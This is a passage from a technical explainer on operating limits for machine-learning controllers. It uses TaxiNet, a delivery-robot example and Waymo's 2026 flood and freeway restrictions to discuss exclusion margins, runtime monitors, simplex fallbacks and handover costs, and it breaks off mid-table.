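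Limits can also come from measured performance. Kaakai and Raffi (2023), in *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models*, studied a network that inspects welds on car axles at a Renault factory. With Renault, they identified brightness and blur as the two image properties that affected the network most. They then tested it on images with altered brightness and blur and set the limits where its score dropped sharply.

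Of the three approaches, this one shows most directly where a network works, but only for the properties that the engineers vary. Testing brightness and blur separately can also miss a picture whose brightness and blur are each acceptable but together make it impossible to classify. An independent laboratory checked the resulting alarms on 11,000 pictures. The alarms caught at least 90% of the clearly degraded pictures, but between 21% and 32% of the alarms were false. The laboratory judged each alarm by how degraded the picture was, not by whether the network had misclassified the weld, so the test does not show how well the limits separate the network's right answers from its wrong ones.

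It makes sense to combine the approaches. For the taxiing camera, engineers could use a hazard analysis to identify brightness as an attribute, set its widest possible range at 40 to 220 from the training pictures, and narrow that to 60 to 200 through tests. If a search then found failures caused by the aircraft's shadow, they could add a row for it. They could predict when the shadow will be in view from the sun's position, the cloud cover and the aircraft's heading, so they wouldn't need a shadow detector.

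## Excluding failure regions and what that costs

Most operational design domains change after they are first written. When a search or an accident shows that a controller fails in some of the permitted conditions, engineers can exclude those conditions. This works quickly and leaves the network unchanged. But the excluded region has to be larger than the failure region, and people still want to make the trips that the exclusion rules out.

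### From a failure region to an exclusion

Testers often define a failure region by conditions that a vehicle can't observe in time. In a simulator, they can set the depth of water on a road, but a car two streets away can't measure that depth. The exclusion therefore has to rely on substitutes, such as a flood warning or a map of low-lying roads. No substitute matches the real condition exactly, since heavy rain often causes no flooding and a burst water main can flood a street on a dry day.

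Engineers also have to choose a shape. Failure regions tend to have irregular edges, while operators need limits they can read and check. In an invented example, a robot's camera fails when the sun is low and almost straight ahead. Let $h$ be the sun's height in degrees and $a$ the angle between the robot's heading and the sun's direction. Tests show that the robot fails where

$$\frac{h}{20} + \frac{a}{40} < 1.$$

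If the robot heads directly towards the sun, it fails whenever the sun is less than 20 degrees above the horizon. This limit falls steadily as the robot turns away, to 10 degrees when it heads 20 degrees to one side and zero at 40, so the failure region is a triangle when sun height is plotted against the angle between the heading and the sun. The simplest exclusion that contains the triangle is a rectangle, "sun below 20 degrees and within 40 degrees of the heading", which is twice as large as the failure region. Two rectangles side by side would be 1.5 times as large, and four would be 1.25 times as large. Each extra rectangle has edges that engineers must test, so adding more is worthwhile only if the robot often meets the conditions that would no longer be excluded.

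The exclusion needs a margin, partly because tests locate the edge of a failure region only roughly. If a run that starts at 1,300 m passes and one that starts at 1,350 m fails, the edge could be anywhere between them, so the exclusion should begin at 1,300 m.

The vehicle also needs time to leave. At speed $v$, with a handover that takes time $T$ and a position error of up to $\epsilon$, the handover must start at a distance of at least

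$$d = vT + \epsilon$$

before the boundary. A vehicle that travels at 5 m/s and needs 20 seconds to hand over must start 100 m before the boundary, plus the position error.

The sample definition for a taxiing camera excluded the stretch of runway from 1,300 to 1,550 m because failures occurred between 1,350 and 1,500 m. The next table adds a 20-second handover and a position error of 3 m. The faster speed, 25 knots (about 12.9 m/s), comes from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024), where an aircraft with a similar camera system taxies at that speed along a wet runway at dusk.

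| | At 5 m/s | At 25 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 1,350–1,500 m | 1,350–1,500 m |
| Exclusion | 1,300–1,550 m | 1,300–1,550 m |
| Stretch where a pilot must be ready or steering | 1,197–1,553 m | 1,040–1,553 m |
| Share of a 2,000 m runway | 18% | 26% |

The failures cover only 7.5% of the runway, so at the higher speed the margins more than triple the stretch that needs a pilot. Slowing down before the boundary would shorten that stretch.

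Sometimes the boundary moves towards the vehicle, so the margin has to be in time instead of distance. If a definition excludes a sun below 10 degrees, a 20-minute evening trip can safely begin while the sun is at 15 degrees or higher, because the sun's height changes by at most 15 degrees an hour. A time margin is much harder to set for storms because their timing is harder to predict.

### Exclusions that every trip must cross

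An operator can enforce many exclusions before departure by refusing a trip or choosing another route. But an aircraft that taxies the whole length of a runway must cross the intersection, so if the learned controller is excluded there, a pilot or another controller has to steer.

Every trip then includes two handovers, one to the pilot and one back. Suppose the network fails at 2% of crossings, the pilot fails at 0.01%, and each handover goes wrong 0.1% of the time. With the exclusion, about 0.21% of trips fail, almost all of them because of the handovers. That is a large improvement on 2%. But if the network failed at only 0.2% of crossings, the exclusion would achieve nothing. (All these rates are invented.)

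A pilot who has to watch the whole trip to steer for part of it also saves little effort. If every aircraft uses a crossing, adding a second source of position data may make more sense than keeping the crossing excluded permanently.

### Waymo's flood limits

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, repeatedly restricted its cars in 2026. The failures that led to these restrictions occurred during operation, not in a falsification search, but the company faced the same choices about how to describe, exclude and repair them.

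On 20 April, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the recall filing published by the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood washed the car into a creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Another empty Waymo car had been stranded in floodwater in the same city earlier that month. The car on 20 April had detected the water, so the fault was apparently in its choice of action, and training it on more pictures of floods would probably not have been enough.

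The same day, Waymo used weather-related controls and changes to its cars' maps to exclude times and places with an elevated risk of flooding on higher-speed roads. Four days later, its safety board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The recall did not take them off the road. Waymo had already applied the new limits to all of them, and because it owns the cars, it had no other owners to notify. In the filing, dated 6 May, the final remedy was still in development, and NHTSA (2026) asked for an amended report describing it.

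The interim limits failed on 20 May, when a sudden storm flooded streets in Atlanta. An empty car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any warning and before Waymo's own triggers took effect, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*. A journalist riding in another Waymo car that day got stuck three times, as Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) reports. The first time, the car had tried to pull over for safety and entered a flooded church car park, which was outside the failure region in the recall because that region covered only higher-speed roads.

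Waymo then widened the exclusion from particular roads to whole cities. By late May, it had paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities, in some cases based only on forecasts, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

Even a broad exclusion can start too late. Before a storm in San Francisco on 18 November, Waymo monitored the forecast for hours and reduced its fleet, but did not stop service until after 11 am. Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026) cites the mayor as saying that at least five cars got stuck in flooded streets. For the next storm, Waymo paused service in the Bay Area at 4 am on 23 November and gave no date for resuming it. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) still described the response to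 the May recall as tighter weather limits and work on additional software safeguards.

### Waymo's freeway limits

Waymo's cars also drove into closed construction zones on freeways. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the software either failed to recognise the zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The next table shows how the company restricted freeway driving, reopened it and restricted it again.

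| Date in 2026 | What happened | Freeway driving |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six entries into planned construction zones in Phoenix, past ramp-closure signs | Restricted until Waymo had made operational changes |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area | Restricted again from 19 May |
| 8 June | Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars | Still restricted |
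| 16–29 June | Cars received new software | Resumed gradually from 25 June |
| 11 November | California banned driverless Waymo cars from its freeways after new incidents | Suspended in all markets |
| 19 November | Waymo filed another recall, for about 4,500 cars | Still suspended |

The restriction Waymo imposed on 19 May was much larger than the failure region. The cars failed at construction zones, but Waymo stopped using freeways altogether. This was a sensible choice for an urgent exclusion, because a map reliably shows where the freeways are, while a work crew can set up a new construction zone overnight.

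The June recall soon had a full remedy, unlike the flood recall. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more priority over other hazards, and slow the car down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help more often.

The remedy was not enough. From 1 October until the November recall, Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). Three of these entries happened on 9 November, three days after the company had restricted its operations to reduce exposure to closures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) imposed its ban two days later, saying the November incidents had occurred despite an earlier restriction and after corrective actions, as CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways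 after construction zone incidents* reports. On 20 November, Waymo was still working on the new remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The company said nobody had reported a collision or injury in the closed-lane events.

These counts don't show whether the June software helped, because they leave out the closures the cars handled correctly before and after the update. The cars may well have encountered more closures because Waymo expanded its California service area in August, so the failure rate per closure could have fallen even though entries continued.

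### What an exclusion gains

The clearest advantage of excluding failure regions is speed. Waymo's flood limits reached every affected car on the day of the accident. After the entries on 18 May, the company took four weeks to begin installing new software, which was quick for a repair that needs diagnosis and testing.

An exclusion also can't cause the kind of regression that retraining caused in TaxiNet, and earlier test results for the remaining conditions still apply. But engineers have to check that the mix of those conditions stays the same. If freeways are excluded, cars spend more time at junctions and near pedestrians, so the overall failure rate changes even though the rate in each condition doesn't.

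Excluding a region also makes the safety claim easier to check. Anyone with a car's position records can find out whether it drove on a freeway, but checking that it handles construction zones requires a representative sample of zones and a definition of correct handling.

### What it costs

Excluding a failure region reduces service, as with the delivery robot that refused trips in low sun. A freeway exclusion leaves most trips possible but makes some slower. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) says that in California the pause could significantly change routes, the length of rides and how Waymo's prices compare with its competitors'.

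Longer routes can also move the risk instead of removing it. Suppose excluding freeways turns a 10 km freeway trip into a 14 km trip on city streets. If the cars have 2.0 harmful incidents per million km on the freeway and 1.8 on the streets, a million trips lead to 20 incidents by freeway and about 25 by street. The exclusion would increase the number of incidents even though the streets are safer per kilometre. It would still be justified if a freeway incident was on average more than 1.26 times as harmful as a street incident. An operator could do the same calculation with real figures before closing a route.

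Excluding a failure region moves some of the risk to other people. When a Waymo car stops at floodwater, its passenger may be safe, but the traffic behind has to find a way round. In San Francisco, one car stopped in the lane with the shallower water and blocked it. In Austin in early May, another blocked traffic at a wet stretch of road that human drivers in the next lane crossed without trouble, according to witnesses in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*. After the third stop in Atlanta, a car with a human driver picked up the journalist, so someone still had to drive through the storm. A full account of the exclusion's effects would include that trip.

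As with the delivery robot, an exclusion also cuts off data from the excluded conditions. Waymo partly avoided this by keeping cars driving in San Antonio without riders while it reviewed its flood procedures, and by continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Such tests produce less data than a full commercial service. Testing in deep water is hardly an option on public roads, so engineers have to use simulation or a flooded test track.

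The list of exclusions tends to grow. If ten independent exclusions each rule out 2% of trips, together they rule out $1 - 0.98^{10}$, or about 18%. Exclusions can also interact. A car barred from a raised freeway has to take the streets below, which may be the ones that flood. Someone who approves each exclusion separately could easily miss these effects, so it helps to rerun the route planning and exposure estimates with all the exclusions applied.

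Finally, an exclusion can create false confidence about undiscovered failures. Suppose a controller fails in 1% of runs, scattered evenly over all conditions, and 1,000 test runs reveal ten failures. An engineer excludes a small box around each failure, and the ten boxes together cover 5% of the conditions. The failure rate outside the boxes is still 1%, but the usual rule of $3/n$ would put it below about 0.3%, because none of the remaining 940 or so runs failed. The rule doesn't apply here because the engineer used the failures to decide which runs to leave out. Another 1,000 random runs outside the boxes would produce about ten more failures and show that the boxes did not capture the cause.

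### Restrictions that change during operation

A permanent exclusion has to allow for the worst state the system might be in. In *An Automated Vehicle Safety Concept Based on Runtime Restriction of the Operational Design Domain*, Colwell, Phan and colleagues (2018) propose changing the domain while the vehicle drives, according to what the system can currently do. A vehicle with a fault can then continue wherever its remaining functions are good enough, instead of always stopping.

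A sensor with a reduced range shows how this could work. Let $r$ be the distance at which a car can detect an obstacle, $b$ its braking rate and $t$ its reaction time. It can stop in time if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = -bt + \sqrt{b^2t^2 + 2br}.$$

With braking at 6 m/s² and a reaction time of half a second, a car with a sensor range of 80 m can drive at up to about 28 m/s and still stop within that range. If dirt on the sensor cuts the range to 20 m, the limit falls to about 13 m/s, which is too slow for a freeway but fast enough for many city streets. A limit that adjusts to the sensor's range would exclude freeways only until somebody cleaned the sensor. With a fixed limit, designers would have to exclude freeways permanently or assume that the sensor is always clean.

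This approach depends on the system detecting its own faults. If a car doesn't detect that its sensor is dirty, it will keep operating in the larger domain. The number of cases also grows quickly, since ten parts that can each be working or degraded have 1,024 possible combinations. Engineers can avoid testing a separate domain for each combination by listing the functions that each driving condition or maneuver requires. A freeway might require long-range detection, and a lane change might require a working sensor on that side. This list is much shorter, but it can miss combinations of faults that are harmless separately and dangerous together.

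A margin also doesn't help when a fault is sudden. If the range drops from 80 m to 20 m while the car is doing 28 m/s, the car is immediately outside its new domain. Even braking hard, it needs about 2.6 seconds and 52 m to slow to 13 m/s, not counting its reaction time. For faults this sudden, engineers need a second sensor or a lower speed from the start.

Outside events can also change the domain. Waymo adjusts its operations according to forecasts, alerts and live weather. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* describes rules that let emergency officials mark an area electronically and order a driverless fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes. At 25 mph, a car covers at most 1.3 km in that time, and less with traffic lights. If officials mark a larger area, cars near its centre will not get out in time, so the company also needs to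 know where inside the area they can stop without getting in the way.

### What should reopen an excluded condition

A new software version is not by itself evidence that the failures have stopped. Waymo's closed-lane remedy is one example. Another is its late 2025 update, which was meant to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether that update had failed, because most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed it.

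Engineers can work out in advance how well a repaired controller must perform. Let $e$ be the exposure of the excluded condition, $f_0$ the failure rate elsewhere, and $F$ the highest acceptable overall rate. The failure rate in the reopened condition, $f_r$, must then satisfy

$$f_r \le \frac{F - (1-e)\,f_0}{e}.$$

Suppose $F$ is 0.1% and $f_0$ is 0.08%. The next table gives the resulting limit and the number of clean test runs that would support it with 95% confidence.

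| Exposure of the excluded condition | Highest acceptable failure rate there | Clean runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.08% | 144 |
| 5% | 0.48% | 625 |
| 25% | 0.16% | 1,875 |

The first row shows why an overall limit is not enough. The formula would let a rare condition reopen even if one trip in 50 failed there, which is too risky for anyone who often travels in that condition. It makes sense to set a separate maximum failure rate for each condition, with a lower one where failures are more severe.

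The runs must also be independent. Waymo's 13 entries in April and May happened on only three dates, and all its cars use similar software, so several cars in a row can make the same mistake at one confusing set of cones. If 600 cars pass the same closure correctly, that is good evidence about that closure but little evidence about others. To support a failure rate below 0.5% per closure, engineers would need correct passes through about 600 different closures, with varied layouts, lighting and traffic.

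Test drives with a specialist behind the wheel can provide some of this evidence. But the specialist will usually take over before the car does anything dangerous, so a drive without incidents may only show that the specialist was alert. For each takeover, engineers should simulate what the car would have done next and count the takeover as a failure if the car would have entered the closed lane.

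Engineers can also count the events that lead up to a serious failure. In the taxiing example from *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, an aircraft first exceeds the allowed distance from the centreline and then sometimes leaves the side of the runway. The smaller deviations should be much more common, so engineers can detect a change in their rate sooner. But retraining can alter how often a deviation leads to the aircraft leaving the runway, so engineers should check this in simulation before they rely on the deviation rate.

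The DMV has publicly said that Waymo must provide evidence that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The DMV will then review whether freeway driving can resume. The requirement covers more than closed lanes, presumably because in one of the November incidents a car tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV's statement, as CBS News reports it, includes no failure rate or number of tests, so people could still disagree about how much evidence is enough.

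Reopening in stages limits the harm if the evidence turns out to be wrong. An operator could begin with a few cars on a few routes and decide beforehand what results would close the condition again. Each stage has to be long enough to reveal a problem. If cars enter one closed zone in 200, a trial that covers 100 different closures has only a 39% chance of including an entry. With 600 closures, the chance is 95%.

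## Detecting the boundary in operation and handing over safely

An exclusion depends on a runtime monitor detecting the start of the excluded condition in time. When the monitor raises an alarm, the system switches to a fallback, such as a simpler controller, a person or a safe stop. In the delivery-robot example so far, the robot is assumed to recognise every trip in low sun on wet ground and never mistake another trip for one. Real monitors make both mistakes, and fallbacks also fail, so an exclusion is usually less effective in practice than in design.

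### Signals the machine can observe

A machine often cannot observe the conditions that engineers set in a simulator, such as the depth of water on a road. For the delivery robot, wet ground is the difficult condition to detect. A pavement may still be wet from a shower that ended an hour ago, and a weather report for the whole city will sometimes be wrong about one street.

*Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy* (Torfah, Junges and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that uses TaxiNet as its example, advises engineers to exclude signals that the machine cannot observe or that are unreliable before they build a monitor. A monitor for TaxiNet could use the weather and the time of day, but probably should not use the camera images or the network's output, since an image that misleads the network could also mislead the monitor. Engineers can sometimes estimate a missing quantity from the history of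 other signals. For example, an aircraft whose heading keeps swinging from side to side may be receiving bad position estimates.

If two situations produce the same signals, no monitor can tell them apart. Suppose a network fails under dark cloud when the runway markings are worn, and nothing on board measures wear. Of 200 simulated runs under dark cloud, 60 have worn markings and fail. A monitor that receives only the cloud type can raise an alarm in all 200 runs, with 140 false alarms, or in none, with 60 missed failures. A map of worn markings would give the monitor the information it lacks, which more simulated runs would not.

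### Direct checks and detectors of unfamiliar input

The simplest monitor compares measured values with written limits, such as "sun at least 10 degrees above the horizon". Engineers can read and test such a rule, and often prove that the software applies it correctly, but the monitor detects only the conditions that somebody listed.

An out-of-distribution detector looks for inputs unlike the training data. It needs no list of bad conditions, so it may catch a problem that nobody foresaw. But a network can handle an unfamiliar image correctly and get a familiar one wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore argues that detecting unfamiliar data very well can give a false impression of safety, and that developers should judge a monitor by how well it discards the network's wrong predictions.

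Dario and colleagues judged three monitors this way on their network for finding the runway during landing. The first checked directly whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the approach cone. The second measured four properties of each picture, including brightness and the amount of edges, and rejected the picture if any of them was extreme compared with the training set. The third recorded the range of the network's internal values during correct detections in training and rejected detections whose values fell outside it.

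The test used 2,212 synthetic pictures of 79 runways that the network had not seen in training. The network got 20.2% of the pictures wrong, by a fairly strict standard for how closely its outline had to match the runway. The first three columns of figures below are shares of all pictures, and the last is calculated from them.

| Monitor | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Correct but rejected | Error rate among accepted pictures |
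|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Approach cone | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar pictures | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| Cone and internal values | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors caught about half of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all pictures. Rejecting 41% at random would have caught 41% of the errors, so the pictures that passed all three checks were only slightly more trustworthy than the full set. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

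The approach cone did little better than chance, probably because it describes a normal landing rather than where this network fails. The test also left out the limits on weather and light. An exclusion drawn around known failures should catch more errors per rejected picture, if the aircraft can observe the condition that defines the exclusion.

The group then degraded the pictures with blur, fog, noise and changes in brightness. The detector of unfamiliar pictures caught far more errors than before, but it also rejected many pictures that the network got right. In the thickest fog, it rejected about 95% of the pictures, although the network was wrong on only 29%, so an aircraft flying into such fog would have lost the use of the network almost completely. At a medium level of frosted blur, which the four properties apparently capture poorly, the detector caught only about 16% of the errors.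 The monitor of internal values did worse than the detector on most of the degraded pictures, and it caught about 6% of the errors under the strongest noise.

These figures are for single images, but a robot makes many checks on every trip. If it checks once a second for ten minutes and each check has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 99.8% of trips will have at least one. Reducing that share to 3% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.005% per check. Successive images look alike, so real false alarms cluster and this calculation overstates the share of trips affected, but the rate per image still can't be used as the rate per trip. Requiring several alarms in a row removes many false alarms but also delays true ones.

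### Learning a monitor from closed-loop failures

An error in one image may do no harm in the closed loop, so a monitor can instead learn to predict whether the whole system is about to violate its specification. The falsification runs already contain the necessary training examples. The first five steps below follow Torfah and colleagues' tutorial.

1. Engineers simulate the closed loop in a wide range of conditions and record every run, passing or failing. In the TaxiNet example, the aircraft must not be more than 2.5 m from the centreline for more than ten time steps.
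2. They keep only the signals that the machine can observe reliably, and add any estimates calculated from them.
3. They cut each run into short windows of equal length, starting at any point in the run. This stops the monitor from depending too much on how a run began. An aircraft soon recovers from a small patch of skid marks, for instance, so the monitor needs to know only whether the marks have continued for some time.
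4. They label each window according to what happened next. How far ahead they look, the prediction horizon, depends on how long the fallback needs.
5. They resolve contradictions, where identical windows have different labels.
6. They train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.
7. They simulate new runs, look for cases where the classifier is wrong, add those to the training data and train it again.

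For example, a 30-second run with one reading a second yields 16 windows if each window has five readings and the horizon is ten seconds. If the aircraft breaks its specification at the 24th reading, the last seven windows get the label "about to fail" and the first nine do not.

The seventh step is to run falsification again, this time on the monitor, to find missed failures and false alarms. The loop can end when the monitor's verdicts match the outcomes of fresh runs often enough. *EvoEye* (2026) applies the same idea to monitors for automated driving by choosing scenarios that expose the current monitor's weaknesses within a limited simulation time. It also notes that a fixed set of rules gains little from extra data, so the loop needs a monitor with enough capacity to learn.

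*Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025) tested a variation of a later, counterexample-guided method by Torfah and colleagues. A simulated car had to avoid a parked one and braked when the monitor raised an alarm. In the simplest of three scenarios, decision trees led to very few collisions and a stable alarm rate. In the other two, which were more complex, the trees overfitted and raised alarms far more often than the danger justified. This is modest evidence from a bachelor's thesis with two cars in each scene, but the problem is likely to get worse in real traffic.

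Cluitmans restates a strict definition of the operational design domain. Let $\sigma$ be a sequence of observations, $\tau$ a run of the system that could have produced it, $\varphi$ the specification and $d$ the prediction horizon. Then $\sigma$ lies inside the domain only if

$$\text{for every } \tau \text{ with } \mathrm{obs}(\tau)=\sigma \text{ and every } d\text{-step continuation } \tau',\quad \tau\tau' \text{ satisfies } \varphi.$$

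Under this definition, one possible bad outcome is enough to put an observation outside the domain. In the example with worn markings, all 200 runs under dark cloud would count as outside. Applying the definition literally is rarely practical, so engineers accept some missed failures in return for fewer false alarms.

A correct alarm can also come too late. Cluitmans therefore measured late alarms and actual violations with the monitor and the brakes connected, instead of relying only on whether the predictions were right. For a car that travels at speed $v$ towards a stationary obstacle, reacts in time $t$ and brakes at rate $b$, the warning must come at least

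$$h = t + \frac{v}{2b}$$

before the collision would occur. At 15 m/s, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², this is 1.75 seconds. With a warning of one second, the car hits the obstacle at about 11.6 m/s, even though the prediction was correct. A longer horizon gives more time but usually causes more false alarms, because it is harder to predict ten seconds ahead than two.

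A learned monitor is also specific to one version of the controller. After the controller is retrained, the old monitor may raise alarms in conditions that the new network handles well and miss failures that the retraining introduced. Engineers then need to label runs of the new controller and repeat the loop.

### Monitors that overestimate risk on purpose

A monitor can output the probability of a failure in the near future instead of a yes or no, and engineers can choose the probability that triggers an alarm. In *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, Skurka, Junges and colleagues (2026) build such monitors for systems whose true state is partly hidden. In one example, an aircraft is about to land while vehicles move on the ground, and its sensors give only approximate positions for the vehicles.

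They learn a hidden Markov model, which describes how likely the system is to move from each state to every other, and what the sensors would show in each state. Some transitions are rare in the training runs, so an exact probability for them would be mostly guesswork. The group therefore learns a range for each probability. The monitor considers every model $H$ that fits within those ranges and reports the highest risk:

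$$M(\sigma) = \max_{H} R_H(\sigma),$$

where $R_H(\sigma)$ is the risk of a violation under model $H$ after observations $\sigma$.

In an invented example, a waiting vehicle pulled out onto the runway in 3 of 100 recorded cases. The learned range for this risk might be 1% to 8%, so the monitor would use 8%. With an alarm level of 5%, the aircraft would abort the landing. If the vehicle pulled out in 300 of 10,000 cases, the range might narrow to 2.7–3.3%, and the landing could go ahead. The monitor is therefore most conservative where there is least data. To use simulation time well, the group runs more simulations around observations where the range is wide.

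In a test with two simulated robots, a monitor that used exact probabilities underestimated the risk in almost half the cases, while one that used probability ranges almost always overestimated it. The monitor with ranges also did better than classifiers and regressions trained directly on the same amount of data. The targeted simulations made a clear difference on some problems but almost none on others.

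The method depends on knowing which variables make up the state. When some of them were withheld in a test based on snakes and ladders, the cautious monitor underestimated some risks. The number of states is also a limit. On an airport model with about 10,800 states, every method's estimates were far from the ideal, and the computation for one with about 21,500 did not finish within 12 hours. A camera-based system would have far more states unless engineers could first reduce its images to a few quantities.

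### The simplex architecture

A simplex architecture pairs an unverified high-performance controller with a simpler, verified one. A switching rule gives control to the verified controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could no longer guarantee safety. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) adapts this design to neural networks.

The recoverable region $R$ contains the states in which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If $\beta$ is the fallback's rule for choosing actions and $f$ gives the next state, then

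$$s \in R \;\Rightarrow\; f(s,\beta(s)) \in R,$$

and $R$ contains no unsafe state. This is the condition that a verifier tries to prove for a trained network, here applied to the much simpler fallback.

Phan and colleagues' example is a small simulated rover with a top speed of 0.8 m/s that can brake at 1.6 m/s², so it needs 0.2 m to stop from full speed. The group adds a safety distance of 0.2 m and 1 cm for obstacles that protrude between the sensors' lines of sight, which brings the minimum distance at full speed to 0.41 m. Every 0.1 seconds, the program simulates the network's proposed action. If that action would bring an obstacle too close for the rover to stop safely, the fallback brakes instead.

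Unlike a monitor of the operational design domain, this rule does not depend on recognising low sun or worn markings, so it can catch failures that no exclusion describes. But it requires a reliable measurement of the state and a good model of the machine. For TaxiNet, the switching rule would need a position measurement from another source, and satellite positioning is too coarse for the 1.5 m limit.

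The original simplex architecture left the fallback in control until someone manually restored the other controller. If control returns automatically, the return condition must be stricter than the condition for taking over. Otherwise, the rover could brake at 0.40 m, return to the network at 0.42 m and brake again a moment later. Rapid switching can make a machine jerk or swing even if each controller is stable alone, and every handover adds a chance of failure. Phan and colleagues' rover returns to the network only when the nearest obstacle is at least 0.81 m away. The 0.4 m difference is the distance it covers in five steps at full speed. Their other method simulates the network for several steps and returns control only if no new switch would follow.

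While the fallback is in control, their system also retrains the network. It simulates what the network would have done and applies a large penalty if the action would have left the recoverable region. The fallback took over in 456 of 10,000 runs, which led to about 71,000 updates. The group then tested the network without the fallback from 1,000 starting positions. The number of runs with an unrecoverable action had fallen from 100 to 8, and the number that reached the target had risen from 865 to 970. Another three million samples of ordinary training helped less. The obstacles were in the same places throughout, so the gain may be smaller if they were placed differently.

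How the network learns from a takeover matters a lot. In a separate experiment with a pendulum, the group replaced each unrecoverable action with the fallback's action and trained the network on the replacement. These networks chose an unrecoverable action in all 1,000 test runs, while networks penalized for their own unrecoverable actions never chose one in testing. Engineers who train a controller with its fallback switched on should therefore record the mistakes that the fallback prevents.

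Retraining the network in operation does not affect the safety argument as long as that argument depends only on the fallback and the switching rule. However, it invalidates earlier estimates of how often the network fails or needs the fallback. The draft aviation standard covers only models that stay fixed in use, so an aircraft developer would have to collect the samples in flight, retrain on the ground and test the new version before release.

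### Safe stops and human takeover

Braking to a stop is the simplest fallback, but it isn't always safe. The Waymo car that pulled over in Atlanta's storm entered a flooded car park, the kind of hazard the fallback was meant to avoid. In Phan and colleagues' simulated artificial pancreas, the fallback switches off the insulin pump. This doesn't remove insulin the patient has already received, so the fallback has to start before the blood sugar is low.

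A stop can also break the specification. An aircraft that taxies at 12.9 m/s and brakes at 1 m/s² needs about 83 m to stop. If it points two degrees away from the centreline when the network stops steering and nothing else takes over, it ends up about 2.9 m further to the side. It may still be on the runway, but well beyond the 1.5 m limit.

Handing over to a person takes longer, because the person has to notice the alarm, understand the situation and choose an action. Slowing the machine down in the meantime helps, provided something reliable can still steer it. Until the person confirms the takeover, the machine also needs a plan in case they don't respond.

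Alarms also tend to come at the same time, which is a problem for remote operators. Suppose a company receives 1,000 delivery requests over a 12-hour day, and 61 of them go to a remote operator for 15 minutes each. This work needs 1.3 operators on average. But low sun affects the whole city at once, and if 32 of those 61 requests fall within the same hour, that hour needs eight operators. With only two, most robots would have to wait, perhaps in places where waiting is dangerous.

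### The delivery robot with a real monitor

Suppose the monitor misses 20% of trips in low sun on wet ground and stops 3% of the others. As before, bad conditions make up 4% of requests, and the old network fails in 5% of trips there and 0.05% elsewhere. The share of requested trips that fail under the learned controller is

$$0.04 \times 0.2 \times 5\% + 0.96 \times 0.97 \times 0.05\% \approx 0.087\%.$$

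The monitor sends about 6.1% of trips to the fallback (0.04 × 80% + 0.96 × 3%). About 47% of those alarms are false, because good trips are much more common than bad ones. If the exposure were only 0.5%, about 88% of the same monitor's alarms would be false. An operator who usually finds nothing wrong may start to dismiss the alarms.

If the fallback fails in 1% of its trips, it adds about 0.061 percentage points to the overall failure rate, for a total of 0.147%. That is lower than the original 0.248% but higher than the 0.117% from retraining alone. Each false alarm raises the risk of failure here, because it moves a trip from a controller that fails once in 2,000 trips to one that fails once in 100. To match retraining alone, the fallback would have to fail in no more than about 0.5% of its trips.

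| Set-up | Failures per 100,000 requests | Unserved trips |
|---|---|---|
| Old network, no monitor | 248 | 0 |
| Retrained network, no monitor | 117 | 0 |
| Old network, and the robot refuses trips after an alarm | 87 | 6,080 |
| Old network, and a fallback that fails in 1% of its trips | 147 | 0 |
| Old network, and the retrained network as the fallback | 121 | 0 |
| Retrained network, and a fallback that fails in 1% of its trips | 143 | 0 |

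Refusing trips results in the fewest failures, but if each failure counts as 50 lost trips, the total loss is about 10,400 trips, compared with 5,840 for retraining. Switching between the two networks would lead to 88 failures with perfect detection, but with this monitor it leads to 121, slightly more than using the retrained network all the time. The last row assumes that the monitor is equally accurate with the retrained network. That network already does as well as the fallback in low sun, so switching only adds risk on good trips.

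How sensitive the monitor should be depends on the fallback. The next table compares three settings, all with the old network.

| Monitor | Trips sent to the fallback | Total failure rate if the fallback fails in 1% | Total failure rate if it fails in 0.1% |
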